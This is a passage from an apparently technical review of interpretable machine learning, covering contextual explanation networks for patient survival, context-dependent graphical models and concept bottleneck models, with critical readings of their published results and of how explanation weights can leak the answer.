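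Another way to combine a CRF with a neural network is to apply the CRF to the network's hidden units. The score is then vₜ · h(c), where h(c) is a list of hidden activations and the weights vₜ are the same for everyone. This neural CRF still rules out impossible sequences, but the hidden units have no names, so a doctor can't interpret a weight of +2 on hidden unit 17. In the contextual explanation network, the hidden units determine the weights, which multiply named features such as cancer.

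### Patients whose date of death is unknown

Many medical studies end while some patients are still alive, and other patients drop out. Statisticians call these cases censored. Leaving them out would make survival look too short, because patients who live longer are more likely to outlast the study.

A CRF can use partial information about a patient's survival. If a patient was alive at the end of the first interval and then left the study, the sequences 000, 001 and 011 remain possible. The likelihood for this patient is the sum of the three sequences' probabilities, 0.87. If the patient left after the second interval, only 000 and 001 remain, and the likelihood is 0.50. For a patient whose date of death is known, the likelihood is the probability of the one correct sequence.

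Training minimises the negative log-likelihood plus two penalties:

C₁ Σ ‖θₜ‖² + C₂ Σ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖² − log L

The first is the usual penalty on large weights, and the second penalizes abrupt changes between consecutive intervals. The printed formula for L sums the patients' probabilities, but a joint likelihood is their product, so an implementation should sum their logarithms instead.

### Results on two sets of hospital patients

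Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested the design on two public data sets. SUPPORT2 has records of 9,105 critically ill patients, and the researchers divided three years of survival into 156 weeks. The PhysioNet 2012 challenge data cover 4,000 intensive care patients, with 37 kinds of measurement over 48 hours. For these patients, the researchers divided survival into 60 daily intervals.

In the PhysioNet data set, the context is the full series of measurements, averaged over half-hour periods, and the features are the last available value of each measurement. In SUPPORT2, the same 50 variables serve as both context and features, so changing a variable can change its own weight, as in the x² example. The chart of weights may therefore not show what would happen if the variable changed. The researchers also entered missing values in SUPPORT2 as −1, while all real values were zero or above, so a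 missing test affects the score as if it were an unusually low result.

The comparison included two classical models of the hazard, the rate at which surviving patients die. In David Cox's model from 1972, each feature multiplies the hazard by a factor that stays the same over time. In Odd Aalen's additive model, each feature adds an amount to the hazard that can change over time. The other baselines were the plain CRF of Yu and colleagues and a neural CRF.

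The accuracy columns show how often a model correctly predicted whether a patient was alive at three times, by which 25%, 50% and 75% of the patients had died or been censored. The last column is the relative error in the predicted time of death, for patients whose date of death was known. These are the SUPPORT2 results:

| Model | 25% (accuracy, %) | 50% (accuracy, %) | 75% (accuracy, %) | Time error |
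|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 84.1 | 73.7 | 47.6 | 0.90 |
| Aalen | 87.1 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 0.98 |
| Plain CRF | 84.4 | 89.3 | 79.2 | 0.59 |
| Neural CRF | 87.7 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 0.62 |
| Contextual explanation network, 2018 | 85.5 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 0.56 |
| Contextual explanation network, 2020 | 84.4 | 96.2 | 83.3 | 0.52 |

The last two rows come from different versions of the work. In the 2020 journal version, Al-Shedivat and colleagues changed all four figures for their own model but none for its competitors. In the survival section, they don't explain the change. The network's lead over the neural CRF at the middle time grew from 1.2 points to 6.6, so the size of the lead depends heavily on how the researchers trained their model. If they retrained only that model, part of the lead may reflect extra tuning.

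In both versions, the explained model is worse than the neural CRF at the earliest time, by 2.2 points in 2018 and 3.3 in 2020. If each patient served as a test case once, the standard error of such a gap is about half a point, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. In the later version, the explained model is also no better than the plain CRF at this time. The description "outperform or closely match" in both versions is therefore too generous for this measure.

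On PhysioNet, the contextual explanation network was best throughout:

| Model | 25% (accuracy, %) | 50% (accuracy, %) | 75% (accuracy, %) | Time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 93.0 | 69.6 | 49.1 | 0.24 |
| Aalen | 93.3 | 78.7 | 57.1 | 0.31 |
| Plain CRF | 93.2 | 85.1 | 65.6 | 0.14 |
| Neural CRF | 93.9 | 86.3 | 68.1 | 0.11 |
| Contextual explanation network | 94.8 | 87.5 | 70.1 | 0.09 |

Its leads over the neural CRF are small, at 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 points. Al-Shedivat and colleagues report that results varied between test groups by about one unit in the last printed digit, but chance alone would normally make groups of 800 patients differ by about a percentage point. If all 4,000 patients were counted and the models' errors were independent, each lead would be between 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors. The results support the claim that readable weights reduce accuracy little, if at all,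 on this task, but they are weaker evidence that such weights improve it.

On both data sets, replacing the classical models with the plain CRF gives the largest improvement at the two later times. The plain CRF has one set of weights for all patients, so it is also easier to interpret than the contextual network. The classical models may have been weak baselines, though. Three of their four accuracies at the latest time are below 50%, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. This suggests a problem with how the researchers fitted or scored them over long periods.

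### Variables recorded too late

A chart can show the network's weights for any patient, with one row per feature and one column per week. From such a chart, Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that their SUPPORT2 model relied on a variable called *hospdead*, which records whether the patient died in hospital. They removed it because it partly reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

The published chart covers two patients and shows seven of the most influential features that remained. The documentation lets readers check when each feature became known. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes most of the features, and AIM-AHEAD's *SUPPORT2*, a copy of the data set's variable table, gives the dates covered by the treatment score.

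| Feature | When it became known |
|---|---|
| Dementia | At study entry |
| Cancer | At study entry |
| Day in hospital at study entry | At study entry |
| Average intensity of treatment | After a period running from day 3 to day 25 |
| Length of stay after study entry | At the end of the stay |
| In a coma or intubated at month 2 | Two months after study entry |
| Severe disability score at month 2 | Two months after study entry |

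Four of the seven therefore contain information from after the start of the study. The two month-2 features are the clearest problem. A patient in a coma at two months is still alive, so a "yes" rules out an earlier death. Both features are levels of a single five-level variable, whose fifth level means that the patient died within two months. The chart does not show whether that level also had a column among the 50 variables. If it did, the model received an explicit record of the early deaths.

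Length of stay is also suspect, because a hospital stay that ends in death lasts as long as the patient survived. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SUPPORT2* (2023) classifies in-hospital death and the month-2 variable as targets (variables to predict), and length of stay as neither a feature nor a target.

Even if the chart's time axis counts weeks after leaving hospital, the month-2 variable would not yet be known for anyone discharged within two months. Starting the forecast at discharge would make the length of stay and the treatment score legitimate inputs, but *hospdead* suggests that the data included patients who died in hospital.

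All the models apparently had access to the same variables, so comparing them is still somewhat useful. But the SUPPORT2 accuracies overstate how well any of the models could predict survival at a patient's bedside, and a flexible model may have gained more than a simple one from the late information. PhysioNet is the better test because its inputs all come from the 48 hours of measurements.

The chart helped the researchers find one bad variable because its name revealed the problem. The chart also showed the other late variables, with large weights, but a variable's weight does not show when its value was recorded. Checking that requires the data set's documentation.

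### Can the context add links between outputs?

The graph of a CRF also shows which outputs do not depend directly on one another. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has diabetes and whether they have asthma, and its graph has no edge between the two. The encoder can be a very large network, so a reader may wonder whether it could link the two diseases in a way the graph does not show.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues address this with a proposition, which assumes that the encoder treats the components of θ as independent given the context, so that P(θ | c) is a product with one term per component. Under this assumption, if the explanation factorises according to a graph, the full model P(y | x, c) factorises according to the same graph. Any edge missing from the explanation is therefore also missing from the full model. The drawback is that no encoder can make up for an edge that the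 designer wrongly left out.

The guarantee holds for the deterministic encoder in the survival experiments, because a distribution concentrated at a single point always factorises. It does not hold in general for mixtures of points, as in a mixture of experts, although Al-Shedivat and colleagues remark that it does. Suppose θ is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), each with probability ½. Each component is then 0 or 1 with probability ½. If the components were independent, (0, 1) would have probability ¼, but it never occurs.

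The error also affects the predictions. Suppose the two components are the log-odds of diabetes and asthma, with no edge between the diseases. Each disease then has a probability of 0.50 under the first atom and 0.73 under the second. Averaged over the atoms, each has a probability of 0.616, and the probability of having both is 0.392. If the diseases were independent, this would be 0.616², or 0.379. With atoms at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), the probability of both is 0.45, compared with 0.25 under independence. The hidden choice of atom acts as a common cause, so the diseases are dependent in the mixture even though they are independent within each atom.

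The proof has another gap when the encoder is random. It splits one average over θ into separate averages for the factors, but a CRF's normalising constant Z generally depends on all the weights at once, which prevents this split. The graph therefore reliably describes the whole model when the encoder outputs a single set of weights, but not necessarily when the model averages over several.

### Graphs that change with the context

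Al-Shedivat and colleagues list as a limitation that all their explanations have the same graph and differ only in the weights on its edges. In some problems, the edges themselves should depend on the case.

An older approach does this with labels on the edges. *Structure Learning of Contextual Markov Networks using Marginal Pseudo-likelihood* (Pensar, Nyman and Corander, 2017) studies networks of discrete variables in which an edge can disappear when other variables take certain values. Suppose poverty, owning chickens and living in a city are all linked. The interaction between poverty and owning chickens is −0.8, but in cities a three-way interaction adds +0.8 and cancels it, so the edge between them exists only in the countryside. The variables that remove an edge must be linked to both of its ends, as living in a city is here.

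The result is one labelled graph that a person can study as a whole, and it doesn't rely on a neural network. The number of possible graphs and labels is enormous, so Pensar and colleagues developed a score for comparing them and proved that it finds the right structure given enough data. In their experiments, these networks predicted better than ordinary ones without labels. However, the context must consist of discrete variables in the graph, so it can't be a satellite image or a series of blood pressure readings.

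Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn (2024), in *Contextual Directed Acyclic Graphs*, use a neural network to produce a different graph for each context z. The graph has arrows, and no path along them leads back to its starting point. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, plus noise:

xₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ wⱼₖ(z) + εₖ

In one example, about recreational drug use, the variables are how much of each drug a person consumes, and the context is their personality traits. An arrow between two drugs may be present for one person, absent for another and reversed for a third.

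A neural network does not naturally produce graphs without cycles, so a final layer corrects its output. With W as the table of weights, p as the number of variables and W∘W as the table of squared weights, the layer uses the quantity

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + p log s

Within a suitable range of weights, h is zero exactly when the graph has no cycle. Suppose s = 1 and there are two variables, A and B, and the network outputs a weight of 0.8 from A to B and 0.5 from B to A. Then h = −log(1 − 0.8² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.17. For h to be zero, one of the weights must be zero, and the smallest change that achieves this removes the weaker arrow, from B to A. The layer then shrinks the remaining weights as in the contextual lasso. This removes weak arrows and cannot create a cycle. It can also leave some people with more arrows than others.

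In a simulation with five variables, the true graph had three arrows in one context and four in another, and one arrow changed direction. The contextual model recovered both graphs, while a model with one fixed graph recovered neither.

Thompson and colleagues do not interpret the arrows as causes. There is good reason not to, because an arrow's direction can depend on the variances of the variables it connects. Training minimises the total squared error over all the variables. With two correlated variables and no binding limit on the weights, this total is smallest when the arrow points to the variable with the larger variance. If all the noise terms have equal variance, this is the right direction, because the variable at the end of the arrow varies more. Otherwise, recording a mass in grams instead of kilograms could reverse the arrow. Likewise, an arrow may change direction between two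 people only because the variances differ between their contexts.

An obvious use for this approach is to build a network for each patient, such as a graph of how genes interact in one person's tumour. A single measurement of each gene in one tumour is not enough to estimate any correlation, so the model also has to use data from other patients. In their 2026 review, Yao and colleagues explain that a single model for everyone may describe an average case that matches no actual group, or show a trend that reverses within every group.

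Suppose two types of tumour are equally common. Within each type, the levels of two genes vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, but both average 0 in the first type and 2 in the second. Across all patients, the two levels have a correlation of 0.5, so a fixed graph would connect the genes even though they are unconnected within each type.

Making the edges depend on the tumour type does not alone remove this false edge, because the equation of Thompson and colleagues, as written, has no constant that varies with the context. Subtracting the overall average leaves both genes centred on −1 in one type and +1 in the other. A regression without a constant then gives a weight of 0.5 within each type, the same false edge as before. To remove it, the analyst has to subtract each type's own average first or let the constant depend on the context as well. Neither is possible if nobody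 recorded the tumour type or anything that reveals it, and Yao and colleagues note that outcome data alone cannot recover the true relationships within the groups.

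## What if the interpretable features must first be predicted from pixels or text?

The survival models could put weights on cancer and dementia because somebody had already recorded those diagnoses. A photograph or an X-ray comes without recorded features, so a model has to predict them before it can use them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use a model with two parts. The first predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the image, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. People label the concepts in the training images.

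Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. One model graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other identified 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

### One bird, written out

The second part of the bird model is a single linear layer, so every prediction comes with a table like the one for the poor household. The shortened example below uses invented numbers and covers only whether the bird is a yellow warbler. Each score is the probability that the concept is present.

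| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly yellow body | 0.30 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Yellow crown | 0.40 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Black bill | 0.90 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| White belly | 0.20 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | −0.8 |

A total of −0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.31. Someone who can see that the bird is yellow will notice the mistake in the first row.

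The second part of the knee model is a small three-layer network, so it has no fixed weight to list for each concept. When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a linear layer, accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

Using concepts reduced accuracy little or not at all on the knees. The typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, and a quarter of the training data was enough to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the best concept model misidentified 19.9% of photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%. When the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds that no longer matched the species as they had in training, the ordinary network got 63% wrong and the concept models 48 to 50%.

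### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a concept's predicted value with its true value and recomputes the answer. A user who knows the bird's colour but not its species can set "mostly yellow body" to 1, which raises the concept's contribution from 0.9 to 3.0, the total to 1.3 and the probability of a yellow warbler from 0.31 to 0.79.

This works because the model's answer depends on the concepts. Some networks instead predict the concepts alongside the answer, so editing the concepts doesn't change the answer. As with the roof in the poverty example, a concept need not cause the outcome it helps to predict. Koh and colleagues mention a swollen knee, which may help to predict arthritis without causing it.

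On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depended on how heavily training weighted the concepts. A model that learns both parts together minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. With λ at 0.01 instead of 1, the knee model's concepts matched their labels less closely, and correcting them made its answers slightly worse.

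Concepts can also be short texts. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model labelled a photograph "barbershop" largely because it gave a high score to the concept "a sign that says barbershop". The photograph showed no such sign, and deleting the concept corrected the answer.

These results assume that the user's corrections are always right. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) relaxed this assumption in a test on drawings of fictional robots. A known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model after corrections to the concepts it was least certain about.

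| Who corrects | None (%) | Up to 1 (%) | Up to 3 (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| A simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| A language model that looks at the image | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

The first correction brings nearly all the benefit. The imperfect expert does best by stopping there, since further answers may replace correct predictions with wrong ones. The language model was also right about 80% of the time, but it was no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees. The concept model was also weak on knees, so the language model failed on the concept that most often needed correcting.

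Skirzyński and colleagues also showed that a reasonable-looking restriction can remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. They did not allow the weight on knees to be negative, which in effect set it to zero. The model became more accurate before corrections because it no longer used a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept then gained only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction.

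Corrections can also reduce how much people have to check. In a second test, models judged whether completed Sudoku boards were valid and passed doubtful boards to a person. They had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided themselves. The concept model had 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. On clear images, it decided 80% of the boards alone and 84% if a person checked up to three concepts on each doubtful board. An ordinary network decided 3%. Small errors add up when there are many concepts, however. If each concept were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards would have at least one error.

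### Where the concepts come from

Human labels are expensive because, as Skirzyński and colleagues point out, labeling m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. The standard bird collection has 11,788 photographs, each labeled with 312 attributes, for a total of almost 3.7 million labels. This may explain why 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 used the bird collection.

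The bird labels are also noisy. Koh and colleagues kept 112 attributes and took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The labels therefore describe the species more than the bird in the picture. The researchers allowed corrections only for visible parts, but acknowledge their results are still optimistic.

Language models can write the list of concepts instead. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) used 143 concepts that GPT-3 had written for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They labelled the images using CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches a picture. For each image, they compared the score for each concept with the score for its opposite.

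This saves the annotators' time, but correcting the resulting concepts may not help. When Skirzyński and colleagues used concepts written by a language model for the robots, setting one concept to its true value lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 66.6%, and correcting all of them lowered it to 64.1%. They attribute the fall to leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. Even good labels cannot make up for a concept missing from the list. In another test, the concepts covered only the types of foot in the training images. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with new ones.

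Prototype networks, which compare the input with learned examples, need no concept labels at all. In the version by Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, the basic similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between a patch of the input and the prototype in the network's internal representation, and ε is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The contribution is the similarity times a weight. At intervals during training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training example, so that the reader has something to look at. Narayanan and Bergen keep separate prototypes for each variable in a climate map or each band of a satellite image. The cost falls on the reader,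 who has to work out what each patch stands for. Correcting a similarity of 2.4 is also harder than answering whether a bird is yellow.

### What separate predictions lose

The ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts each concept separately. In the warbler example, correcting the body colour left the score for a yellow crown at 0.40, although a yellow bird is quite likely to have a yellow crown. Suppose that, among photographs like this one, the two concepts occur together as follows.

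| | Yellow crown | Other crown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly yellow body | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Other body | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Once the user confirms a yellow body, only the first row remains possible, and the probability of a yellow crown becomes 0.27/0.30, or 0.90. This adds another 1.0 to the total and raises the probability of a yellow warbler from 0.79 to 0.91. The ordinary model has only the separate probabilities of the two concepts, 0.30 and 0.40. It treats the concepts as independent, which implies that they occur together with probability 0.12, so the user has to correct the crown by hand.

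Koh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by correcting related attributes as a group. For example, an answer about wing colour sets "red wings" and "black wings" together. Other concepts are linked by meaning. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that in an ordinary model a user can switch off "animal" and leave "dog" switched on. In its own model, switching off a concept also switches off every concept under it.

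Correcting only some of the concepts can even make predictions worse. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that uses repeated brain scans to assess how a tumour is responding to treatment. Some of its concepts are measurements, and others are percentage changes and thresholds derived from them. When the researchers corrected concepts in random order, the model's score fell below its starting value after more than two corrections. A corrected measurement could contradict an uncorrected percentage. Correcting the most influential concepts first avoided the problem.

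### A joint distribution over the concepts

The stochastic concept bottleneck model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues predicts how the concepts vary together. For each image, a network outputs the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a joint normal distribution over the concepts' logits (their log-odds). During training, the model draws sets of logits from this distribution, turns them into yes-or-no concepts and averages the resulting predictions. It uses the same smooth substitute for sampling as L2X, which lets gradients pass through this step.

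A further penalty pushes entries of the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ towards zero. In a joint normal distribution, a zero entry means that the two corresponding logits are independent given all the others. The non-zero off-diagonal entries are therefore the edges of a graphical model.

When a user corrects a set of concepts S, the model moves their logits to new values η′ and updates the means of the remaining concepts R:

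new μ_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

For two concepts, the matrices are single numbers. Suppose the mean logits are −0.85 for a yellow body and −0.41 for a yellow crown, which correspond to probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40. Each has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.5. The user confirms the yellow body, and the model sets its logit to 2.94, or a probability of 0.95. The crown's new mean is

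−0.41 + (1.5/2) × (2.94 + 0.85) = 2.43

which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. Its variance falls from 2 to 2 − 1.5²/2 = 0.875. With a covariance of zero, the crown would have stayed at 0.40, as in the ordinary model.

A badly chosen η′ can move the logit in the wrong direction. Koh and colleagues had used a fixed value for each concept, the 95th percentile of its logits in the training data for a yes and the 5th for a no. If the 95th percentile is 2.94 but the model already gives the yellow body a logit of 3.5, confirming the concept would lower its logit by 0.56 and the crown's by 0.42. Vandenhirtz and colleagues prevent this by allowing the logit to move only in the direction of the correction. They also limit the move to a 99% confidence region. In the example, this allows a shift of at most √(6.63 × 2) = 3.64, which would put the crown's logit at 0.91.

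Before any corrections, the stochastic model identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary model that also passes on yes-or-no concepts. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 71.7% and 69.7%, and on artificial tables 59.0% and 58.4%. Its lead was clearer on all three after corrections, especially the first few corrections. An older alternative predicts the concepts one after another, each from the image and the earlier concepts. It also benefits from links between concepts but took 15 times as long to make predictions.

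*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds the covariance matrix to an already trained concept model and leaves everything else unchanged. The matrix then helps make the predictions, so the explanation is still built in, despite "post-hoc" in the title. Training the extra part on the birds took 12 minutes, versus two hours for the original model. Switching it off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter if a regulator has already approved the original model.

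The last column of their results shows the benefit of corrections as the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy as the number of corrected concepts rises from none to all 112.

| Model | Accuracy before corrections (%) | Average over all corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4 | 95.5 |
| Stochastic, trained from scratch | 65.5 | 96.7 |
| Covariance added afterwards | 68.4 | 96.8 |
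| The same, trained with simulated corrections | 68.2 | 97.0 |

Including the covariance adds an average of 1.2 to 1.5 points as the user makes corrections. Before any corrections, the stochastic model trained from scratch was less accurate than the ordinary one, the reverse of the earlier result, so its effect on initial accuracy is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one data set. Their added version also did worse than the model trained from scratch when the user made only a few corrections, which is the most realistic case.

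### Adding variables without names

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same mechanism when the list of concepts is incomplete. They add 20 unnamed residual variables, which can carry whatever else in the image helps to predict the answer. The joint normal distribution covers the concepts and the residual variables, so correcting a concept also updates the residual variables. To test the design, they cut the list for the birds from 112 concepts to 22 and a list for 50 animal species from 85 to 9. The table gives the accuracy before corrections.

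| Model | Birds, 112 (%) | Birds, 22 (%) | Animals, 85 (%) | Animals, 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, yes-or-no concepts | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Stochastic with residual variables | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |

Links between concepts barely help when important concepts are missing, but the residual variables recover most of the loss. Correcting all 22 concepts raised accuracy on birds from 68.2% to above 90%, or about one percentage point per correction.

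The residual variables raise accuracy but weaken the explanation. With nine animal concepts, even the true concept values allow only 76.2% accuracy, so the residual variables must account for much of the 91.8%. Residual variables can also make it useless to correct the concepts. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 of them with ordinary training, correcting the bird concepts hardly changed the accuracy. Corrections became effective again when they added a training loss for wrong answers after simulated corrections.

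### Scoring the concepts and the answer together

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each combination of image, concepts and answer an energy, a number that is lower when the parts fit together better:

E = E(image, answer) + λ₁ E(image, concepts) + λ₂ E(concepts, answer)

The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), as in the conditional random field for survival, but with the sign of the score reversed. The last term links the concepts to one another and to the species. After a correction, the model fixes the known concepts and compares the remaining combinations.

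The 112 bird concepts alone have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so training compares only a sample of them. To make a prediction, the model treats each concept as a number between 0 and 1, uses gradient descent to lower the energy, and rounds each number to 0 or 1.

The energy-based model identified 81.2% of the birds, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary concept model. It scored 91.2% against 90.7% on the animals, and 34.3% against 24.6% on celebrity photographs divided into 256 classes. The largest difference was in how often the models got all 112 bird concepts right for the same image, which the energy-based model did 71.3% of the time and the ordinary model 36.4%.

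Accuracy on single concepts, however, rose only from 96.4% to 97.3%, which means an average of 4.0 wrong concepts per photograph for the ordinary model and 3.0 for the energy-based one. Among photographs with at least one error, the ordinary model gets about 6 concepts wrong and the energy-based model about 11. The energy-based model's lists are usually either perfect or quite bad, as one would expect if it first predicts a species and then fills in that species' attributes, which are the same for every bird of the species in this data. The concepts would then partly follow from the answer they are supposed to explain.

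The formula permits this because its first term connects the image directly to the answer. This connection also limits the effect of corrections on the answer. Xu and colleagues found that their model was better than the others at updating the remaining concepts, but its answers after corrections were less accurate than the ordinary model's. On the robots of Skirzyński and colleagues, the accuracy of Xu's model fell from 87.3% to 85.0% after one correct intervention and reached 91.0% only after all the interventions. The ordinary model gained 7.3 points from the first intervention. Robots may be an unfavourable test because their body parts need not be correlated in the way a bird's colours are.

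### A graph drawn by the designer

The methods based on the normal distribution and the energy function learn their links from data. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer specify them. Its model, CREAM, takes a reasoning graph that shows which concepts may influence which other concepts and which answers. Masks inside the network remove every connection that the graph does not allow. Concepts that exclude each other, such as different tail colours, share a softmax, so raising the probability of one lowers the probabilities of the rest.

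One of their data sets, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. In the graph, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to T-shirt, pullover and shirt. The score for T-shirt therefore depends only on "tops", which cannot separate the three garments, so CREAM has an optional side-channel that carries other information from the image to each answer. During training, CREAM randomly switches off the whole side-channel to encourage the model to use the concepts first.

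The table shows accuracy before corrections. The complete clothing dataset adds concepts about seasons, and the face task uses seven other features to predict whether someone is smiling.

| Model | Clothing, incomplete (%) | Clothing, complete (%) | Birds (%) | Faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary concept model | 91.2 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 79.3 |
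| Stochastic | 57.7 | 90.8 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| CREAM without side-channel | 57.1 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| CREAM | 92.4 | 92.4 | 72.9 | 80.9 |

The incomplete clothing data has six concepts that lead directly to an answer, and they divide the ten classes into six groups. Even perfect concepts can therefore identify only six of the ten classes. CREAM without its side-channel stays below this limit. The ordinary model also has no side-channel, but it exceeds the limit by 31 points through leakage.

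Restricting the graph lowers accuracy only slightly on the other data sets, and it can reduce the number of corrections needed. On the two clothing tasks, at most six or nine concepts affect the answer, so CREAM reaches its best accuracy after that many corrections. On the faces, correcting all seven concepts raised its accuracy by about half a point per correction, to the 84.5% achieved with the true concepts. On the birds, all 112 concepts lead directly to the answer, so the graph saves no corrections. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that some corrections lowered the stochastic model's accuracy on the birds. They chose which concepts to correct at random, whereas the main tests by Vandenhirtz and colleagues started with the most uncertain ones.

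The graph could be wrong. Models with causal graphs have the same risk when an expert supplies the graph, though *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) notes that some learn the graph from data instead.

### What the links add to a single explanation

The main reason to model links between concepts is how the model behaves after a person corrects a concept. Without corrections, the stochastic model gives the reader the same kind of list as before, with concepts, scores and weights. The covariance matrix adds 6,216 pairs of concepts, far too many to read. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also offer a version with one matrix for all images, which a person could study once as a description of the data. Before corrections, this version was less accurate than the one with a new matrix for each image.

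After a correction, the links partly explain the individual case. In the warbler example, the crown's new logit of 2.43 is the sum of −0.41 from the photograph and +2.84 from the user's answer about the body. Showing the two parts separately would tell the reader that the yellow crown was inferred from that answer rather than detected in the photograph. This matters because the inference can be wrong. A male Wilson's warbler has a yellow body and a black cap, so confirming the body colour would wrongly raise the logit for a yellow crown, and the user would have to correct that too.

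Even before anyone corrects a concept, CREAM's graph shortens each explanation by leaving fewer concepts to read. If the last layer is linear, the side-channel adds one number to each class's score, and the explanation can list that number in its own row. In the incomplete clothing data, T-shirt, pullover and shirt all depend on the single concept "tops", so only the side-channel can distinguish them. The extra row would show how much of each score doesn't come from a named concept.

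## Can an explanation that the model used still mislead?

The side-channel in the clothing model passes extra information to the answer openly, in its own row. Extra information can also pass through the explanation itself, because the weights for a household depend on the whole satellite image, a mask depends on every feature, including the dropped ones, and a concept score depends on the whole photograph. If a network learns to put its answer into these numbers, the arithmetic is still exact and the prediction still comes from the explanation alone, but the named features have little to do with the prediction. This failure is usually called encoding for weights and masks, and leakage for concept scores.

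### Weights that carry the answer

Suppose the images alone are enough to tell which households are poor. The encoder can then output a weight of +2 on people per sleeping room for every poor household and −2 for every other one, with all the other weights and the constant at zero. At least one person sleeps in each room, so the score is at least 2 for poor households and at most −2 for the others. If a poor household and one that isn't poor both have two people per sleeping room, their contributions are +4 and −4, and their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. The image decided both cases, and the survey answer only made the score more or less extreme, but someone who read either explanation would think that crowding had decided the case.

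Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe this as a failure mode of their own design. The encoder ends up with one set of weights per class, so the weights alone reveal the answer. They think this is more likely when the context already contains everything in the features, as when both come from the same film review, or when the features predict poorly even in the right context, so the network gains nothing by using them.

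They produced the failure on artificial three-dimensional points, using each point's height as the context and its other two coordinates as the features. Height alone separated the two classes perfectly. A network with a dictionary of two linear models used each model for only one class, so neither model's boundary separated the classes. Jethani and colleagues warn that any network trained to output a linear model's parameters for each input could encode the answer in the same way.

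### A reward for leaving the answer open

The remedy that Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose uses the conditional entropy H(Y | θ). This is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the answer for someone who sees the weights θ but not the features. Training rewards the network for keeping it high. To estimate it, the method applies each household's weights to the survey answers of all B households in a training batch and averages the predictions:

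H(Y | θ) ≈ −(1/B) Σᵢ Σ_y P(y | xᵢ, θᵢ) log₂ [ (1/B) Σⱼ P(y | xⱼ, θᵢ) ]

Consider a household that the model calls poor with probability 0.95. If the household's weights would also give 0.95 for every other household, its term in the sum is only 0.29 bits. If the same weights would call half of the other households not poor, so that the average is 0.5, the term is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. The published equation lacks the minus sign, and maximising it as printed would reward encoding. On the artificial points, the reward moved both boundaries so that each separated the two classes within its own range of heights.

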